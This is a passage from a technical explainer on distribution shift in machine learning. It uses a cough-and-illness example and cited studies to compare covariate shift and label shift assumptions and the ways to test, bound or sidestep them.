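Each method did better when its own assumption held. Wrongly assuming covariate shift added more than 8 points to the error. Wrongly assuming label shift added 1 or 2 points when the share of books changed by half, but 6 to 14 when the product category changed completely. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on the size of each shift, so these results do not show that label shift is the safer default. Because the researchers chose the shifts, the errors also do not show how often each kind occurs in practice.

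González and colleagues also changed the product mix and the share of positive reviews together. When the category changed completely, average errors ranged from about 9 to 21 points for averaging the posterior and from about 9 to 24 for Saerens and colleagues' method. With smaller changes in the mix, Saerens and colleagues' method usually did better. González and colleagues classify this combined change as a form of covariate shift and recommend methods like Saerens and colleagues' for it. But changing the share of positive reviews within each category changes the posterior, so covariate shift no longer holds. The result is therefore evidence that these methods can tolerate some change in the product mix on top of a change in prevalence, but not that they suit covariate shift.

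In another experiment, González and colleagues changed prevalence by adding or removing only positive book reviews, which altered the mix of products among positive reviews. The methods designed for label shift became less accurate. Averaging the posterior became more accurate than under an ordinary label shift, but only because two errors partly cancelled each other. The researchers warn that corrections for label shift can do harm in such cases.

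A reviewer's opinion shapes the text of the review, so the prediction problem was anticausal in all of these experiments. The better method still depended on whether the researchers had selected reviews by opinion or by product.

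## What further information would decide between the assumptions

In the cough example, covariate shift predicts that 31% of the people who cough in the test data are ill, and label shift predicts 80%. A clinic can check this by testing a few of them for the illness.

### A few test labels

Suppose the clinic tests ten randomly chosen people with a cough, and seven are ill. Dividing the probability of this result under label shift by its probability under covariate shift gives

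(0.8/0.308)⁷ × (0.2/0.692)³ = 2.6⁷ × 0.289³ ≈ 19,

so the result favours label shift by about 19 to 1. Each ill person multiplies the ratio by 2.6, and each well person divides it by about 3.5.

Logarithms show how many labels the clinic should expect to need. If label shift is true, each label adds an average of

0.8 × ln 2.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.289 = 0.516

to the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 100 to 1 has a logarithm of 4.6, so it takes about nine labels on average. If covariate shift is true, about eight labels give equally strong evidence for it. The clinic may be unlucky, however. When label shift is true, nine labels have only a 44% chance of reaching 100 to 1, while twenty have a 91% chance. Testing people without a cough is less efficient, because the two predictions for them are closer together, at 2.7% and 20%. It would take about 19 labels.

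The clinic can limit testing to people with a cough, since both assumptions predict an illness rate for that group, but it must choose whom to test within the group at random. Suppose covariate shift holds, but doctors are nine times as likely to test a person with a cough who is ill as one who is well. The odds of illness among those tested rise from 4:9 to 4:1, so 80% are ill, which is the rate label shift predicts.

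The ratio also compares only these two hypotheses. If an outbreak were followed by over-recruitment of people with a cough, as described earlier, about 55% of those with a cough could be ill. If 55 of 100 people tested were ill, the ratio would be 28 to 1 in favour of covariate shift. If 60 were ill, it would be about 2,100 to 1 in favour of label shift. But covariate shift predicts about 31 and label shift about 80, so either result would be strong evidence against both hypotheses. The analyst should therefore also compare the observed rate with each prediction.

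With labels for enough randomly chosen test cases, the analyst doesn't need either assumption. About 2,400 labels would determine the prevalence to within two percentage points, even if it were close to 50%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* gives a procedure for building prediction sets that include the true class for 90% of the cases in each class. It uses labelled test cases to set a separate threshold for each class. With two classes and 95% confidence, it needs at least 42 labelled cases of each class, and if a class has fewer, it has to include that class in every set. Finding 42 ill people by random testing would take about 250 tests if 16.7% of people were ill, and about 84 if half were.

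### Labelled data from earlier settings

If test labels are unavailable, labelled data from several earlier settings can show what has tended to stay the same. Suppose three clinics have these records:

| | Prevalence | Cough rate among the ill | Cough rate among the well | Illness rate among people with a cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Clinic B | 25% | 80% | 20% | 57% |
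| Clinic C | 40% | 80% | 20% | 73% |

Label shift holds between these clinics, and covariate shift does not. To use label shift at a fourth clinic, the analyst also has to assume that it resembles the other three. If smoke has raised the cough rate among well people there, the rate from the earlier records will be wrong for that clinic. Adding more earlier clinics reduces this risk only gradually. Even if ten earlier clinics all had the same cough rates, and the new clinic were drawn at random from the same population, the chance that its rates differ could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

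Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf (2015), in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, show how to use labelled data from several settings even when the mechanism varies between them. If the features cause the class, they recommend averaging the posteriors from those settings. For example, if 20%, 30% and 40% of the people who ate shellfish at three earlier festivals fell ill, the estimate for people who eat it at the next festival is 30%.

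If the class causes the features, one possible assumption is that each class's feature distribution in the new setting is a mixture of its distributions in the earlier ones. This would be reasonable if one hospital used an old scanner, another used a new one, and a third, where the model will be used, had both. The unlabelled features then provably identify both the prevalence and the class-conditional distributions, provided that no mixture for one class can be reproduced from the mixtures for the others. With two classes and two earlier hospitals whose scanners produce different images for each class, the features need at least four possible values, so the presence or absence of a cough would not be enough. The assumption fails if the third hospital buys a scanner that neither of the others had.

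In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018) look for a set of features that gives the same posterior in every setting. Their example has three blood measurements in mice, where the first affects the second and the second affects the third. The task is to predict the second after the mice receive a drug that directly affects the other two. In untreated mice, the third measurement predicts the second better than the first does, but the drug changes the relation between the third and the second. The relation between the first and the second stays the same. Their method uses patterns of independence in the data to rule out causal graphs, then chooses features whose relation to the target stays the same under all the graphs that remain. The analyst doesn't need to know the causal graph in advance.

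The method still assumes that the new setting has no direct effect on the variable to be predicted. Magliacane and colleagues call this assumption strong but think something like it is necessary. They find it reasonable for predicting one gene's activity after another gene is switched off, because switching off a gene directly affects only that gene's activity. In a clinic, a new strain that made people of every age more likely to be ill would violate the assumption.

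They also describe a way to check the assumption, similar to the earlier comparison of cough rates at each age. The check fails if two changes cancel out exactly, as an outbreak and a new medicine did in an earlier example.

### Tests guided by a causal graph

When both datasets have labels, the analyst can directly compare their class-conditional distributions and posteriors. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) proposes statistical tests for the different types of shift. When there are many variables, a causal graph helps the analyst decide which distributions to compare.

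Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a procedure of this kind to explain why classifiers that perform similarly for different groups of patients in one place may not do so in another:

1. Draw a graph showing which variables cause which.
2. For each variable, weight the cases so that its direct causes have the same distribution in both datasets. The weights come from a model that predicts which dataset a case belongs to.
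3. Compare the variable's weighted average in the two datasets. For images, use a classifier's outputs instead of the pixels.
4. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, conclude that the variable's mechanism has changed.

When the researchers compared random parts of the same dataset, the procedure gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. It also correctly located changes they had made themselves.

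They then applied it to a classifier that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They had trained the classifier on cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point in the US data and 13 points in the Colombian data. In their graph, age and sex affect both the condition and the images, and the condition also affects the images.

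The tests found changes at every step. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in prevalence. The images also differed between patients with the same age, sex and condition. For example, among women over 65 with one diagnosis, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the US. The difference in images is evidence against label shift. Since prevalence also changed, the graph gives no reason to expect covariate shift either.

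The other application was a model that predicts which intensive care patients will stay longer than three days. The researchers trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units, where patients differed in age, sex, previous illnesses and treatments. After accounting for these differences, they found no significant change in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the chance of a long stay. Either relation may still have changed, because a statistical test can miss a real change when it has too few cases. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using their procedure to find possible problems, not to certify that something is unchanged. They also note that the reason for admission, which their data did not include, probably affected all the other variables.

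The procedure depends on the graph, which the researchers had to assume. In the cough example, labels in both datasets would make a graph unnecessary, because they would show whether the cough rates within each class or the illness rates with and without a cough had changed. But collecting those labels requires access to the new setting, so Schrouff and colleagues suggest gathering data early from places where developers expect to use a model.

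### Inferring causal direction from data

Analysts cannot learn the causal direction from labelled training data without further assumptions when a cough is recorded only as present or absent. Two processes with opposite causal directions fit the data equally well because they produce the same table of illness and coughing. In the first, illness causes coughs, and 20% of people always cough, 20% never do, and 60% cough only if they are ill, with illness unrelated to which group a person belongs to. In the second, coughs cause illness, and 2.7% of people are always ill, 69.2% never are, and 28.1% are ill only if they cough, with coughing unrelated to the group.

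Schölkopf and colleagues explain that direction is hidden in this way because random influences can switch between completely different mechanisms. An additive noise model rules this out by assuming that

effect = φ(cause) + noise,

where φ is a fixed function and the noise is independent of the cause. For two numerical variables, such a model usually fits in only one direction. The analyst fits a curve that predicts each variable from the other, then checks whether the prediction errors are independent of the variable used to make the prediction. If they are independent in only one direction, the method takes that as the causal direction.

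For example, suppose a cause is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10, and the effect equals the cause plus noise that is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. At every value of the cause, the effect varies over a range of 2. In the other direction, the range depends on the effect. If the effect is 5, the cause can be anywhere from 4 to 6, but if the effect is −1, the cause must be 0. The errors are therefore independent of the input only in the true causal direction. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls this kind of dependence the "statistical footprint" of causal direction.

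The best-known exception is when φ is a straight line and both the cause and the noise are normally distributed. If the line has a slope of 1 and the cause and noise each have a variance of 1, the effect has a variance of 2. We can then predict the cause as half the effect, with errors that have a variance of 0.5. These errors are uncorrelated with the effect, and therefore independent of it, because the two are jointly normal. The model therefore fits in both directions. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a proof that, under some technical conditions, all exceptions fall into five classes, and describes them as rare. *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA* (2012) shows that straight-line relationships can also reveal causal direction if the noise is not normally distributed.

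These results require an assumption about the form of the mechanism instead of one about direction. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (2023) also lists the absence of hidden common causes among the usual conditions. An analyst who finds that no additive noise model fits in either direction learns that an assumption is false, but there may be no warning if one fits in the wrong direction. In the example above, the variable that we called the effect could be the cause, with a mechanism whose noise shrinks near the ends of the range. The data would be identical, so the method would report the wrong direction.

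### Locating the change

Knowing the correct causal direction isn't enough to determine whether the cause or the mechanism changed. Schölkopf and colleagues sketch two ways to find out from the new distribution of the effect alone. Both assume an additive noise model in which φ stays the same and either the cause or the noise has changed, but not both.

One approach works when the noise follows a bell curve and the distribution of φ(cause) is not that of a sum of independent random quantities. The blood measurement described earlier, with a hump at 0 for healthy people and another at 5 for ill people, meets these conditions. If the hump at 5 grows from 10% to 50% of the population while both humps keep the same width, prevalence has changed. If both humps widen but keep their shares, the noise has changed.

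The other approach uses Fourier transforms, which describe a distribution as a combination of waves. Adding independent noise to φ(cause) multiplies their transforms, so the product is zero wherever either transform is zero. Zeros in the training data's transform that are missing from the test data's can therefore show which part changed.

Both approaches fail if the mechanism changes in a way the model excludes. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new medicine raises the measurement by 5 in 44% of well people. About half of the population is then in the upper hump, so the method estimates prevalence at about 50%. The assumption that φ is unchanged rules out this effect of the medicine, but the unlabelled measurements cannot test that assumption.

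### Decisions that do not depend on the choice

An analyst who cannot decide between the assumptions can report both estimates. Among 1,000 people in the cough example, 167 are ill under covariate shift and 500 under label shift. A hospital with 100 free beds for these patients can start looking for more, because both estimates exceed 100. To decide whether to order 500 courses of treatment, it needs to know which estimate is right.

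Decisions about individual people depend on the posterior. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose chance of illness is above some threshold. If treating an ill person does three times as much good as treating a well person does harm, the threshold is 25%. Different thresholds lead to these decisions:

| Threshold | Treat under covariate shift | Treat under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Everybody | Everybody |
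| 10% | People with a cough | Everybody |
| 25% | People with a cough | People with a cough |
| 50% | Nobody | People with a cough |
| 90% | Nobody | Nobody |

At thresholds of 2%, 25% and 90%, doctors can act without choosing an assumption. At 10%, they need more information only about people without a cough, and at 50% only about people with one.

### Bounding the departure from an assumption

The truth may lie outside both assumptions, so it is also useful to know how the answer changes as one of them becomes less accurate. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, start from covariate shift and let the posterior change by a chosen amount. With two classes, their method multiplies everybody's odds of illness by the same factor. In the cough example, this gives:

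| Factor applied to the odds | Chance of illness with a cough | Chance of illness without a cough | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (covariate shift) | 31% | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| 2.25 | 50% | 5.9% | 28% |
| 5 | 69% | 12% | 41% |
| 9 (label shift) | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The unlabelled data cannot determine the factor, but the analyst may not need its exact value. Predicting that people with a cough are ill is more accurate than predicting that everybody is well whenever the factor is above 2.25, which corresponds to a prevalence above 28%. If outside evidence shows that at least 30% of people are ill, predicting from the cough is more accurate at every value of the factor that is still possible.

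Steingrimsson and colleagues likewise recommend using knowledge of plausible prevalences to choose the range of factors. They tested a model that predicts death within ten years of heart surgery. Their source data came from patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target population was the trial's surgery patients. The risk of death in the source population was 18.6%, so they considered target risks from half to twice that, or factors from about 0.4 to 3.5. The model's average squared error ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Giving every patient a 50% chance of death would score 0.25, so whether the model seemed useful depended on the factor.

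Multiplying everyone's odds of illness by the same factor leaves out some plausible explanations. If smoke raised the cough rate and prevalence stayed at 10%, the odds of illness would fall to 0.43 times their training value for people with a cough and rise to 1.5 times for people without one. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) allows the departure from covariate shift to differ between feature values, although the analyst still has to specify it. If the odds in each group can rise or fall by up to a factor of three, prevalence is between 7% and 32%. This range includes the smoke explanation but not the label shift estimate of 50%, so limiting the factor to get a narrower range is useful only if the analyst has good reasons for the limit.

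### Declining to predict

A developer can also decide not to use a classifier on the new data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that examine labelled training data and unlabelled test data, then either reject the test data or return a classifier. With high probability, any classifier returned must have low test error, and the algorithm must accept the test data whenever the training and test features have the same distribution. The second requirement rules out algorithms that avoid mistakes by rejecting everything.

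In the simplest version, some rule of a known form is correct for every training and test case. Suppose a blood measurement separates ill people from well people perfectly at an unknown cut-off. In training, everyone below 4.9 is well and everyone above 5.1 is ill, so the cut-off lies between those values. The algorithm can accept if only 1% of test measurements fall in that gap, because any cut-off within it then misclassifies at most 1% of people, but it should reject if 30% fall there. Another method compares the averages of the features and their products in the two datasets, and rejects if they differ too much. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to numerical predictions and some neural networks. But Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some complicated families of rules, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

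If no rule is always correct, the guarantee depends on λ, the lowest sum of training error and test error that any single rule achieves. In the cough example, λ is 27% under covariate shift, where the best rule is to call everybody well, and 40% under label shift, where the best rule is to call people ill if they have a cough. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the guarantee by removing a term for the lowest possible training error, but the guarantee still depends on λ, which generally cannot be estimated without test labels.

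Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable by considering flipped labels, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs. The algorithm has to accept because the features have not changed, even though its classifier is now nearly always wrong. Acceptance therefore shows that the test features are suitable for the classifier if the relation between features and classes still holds, but it is not evidence that the relation does hold.

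In the cough example, the cough rate has risen from 26% to 50%, so a method that compares averages would reject the test data. The clinic would then avoid relying on either the 16.7% or the 50% estimate, but it would have no predictions. Stavropoulos also describes methods that abstain only on individual cases. The clinic could classify people without a cough as healthy, which would be right for 97% of them under covariate shift and 80% under label shift, and send the others for laboratory tests. Testing a random ten or twenty people with a cough first could show whether testing the rest was worth the cost.
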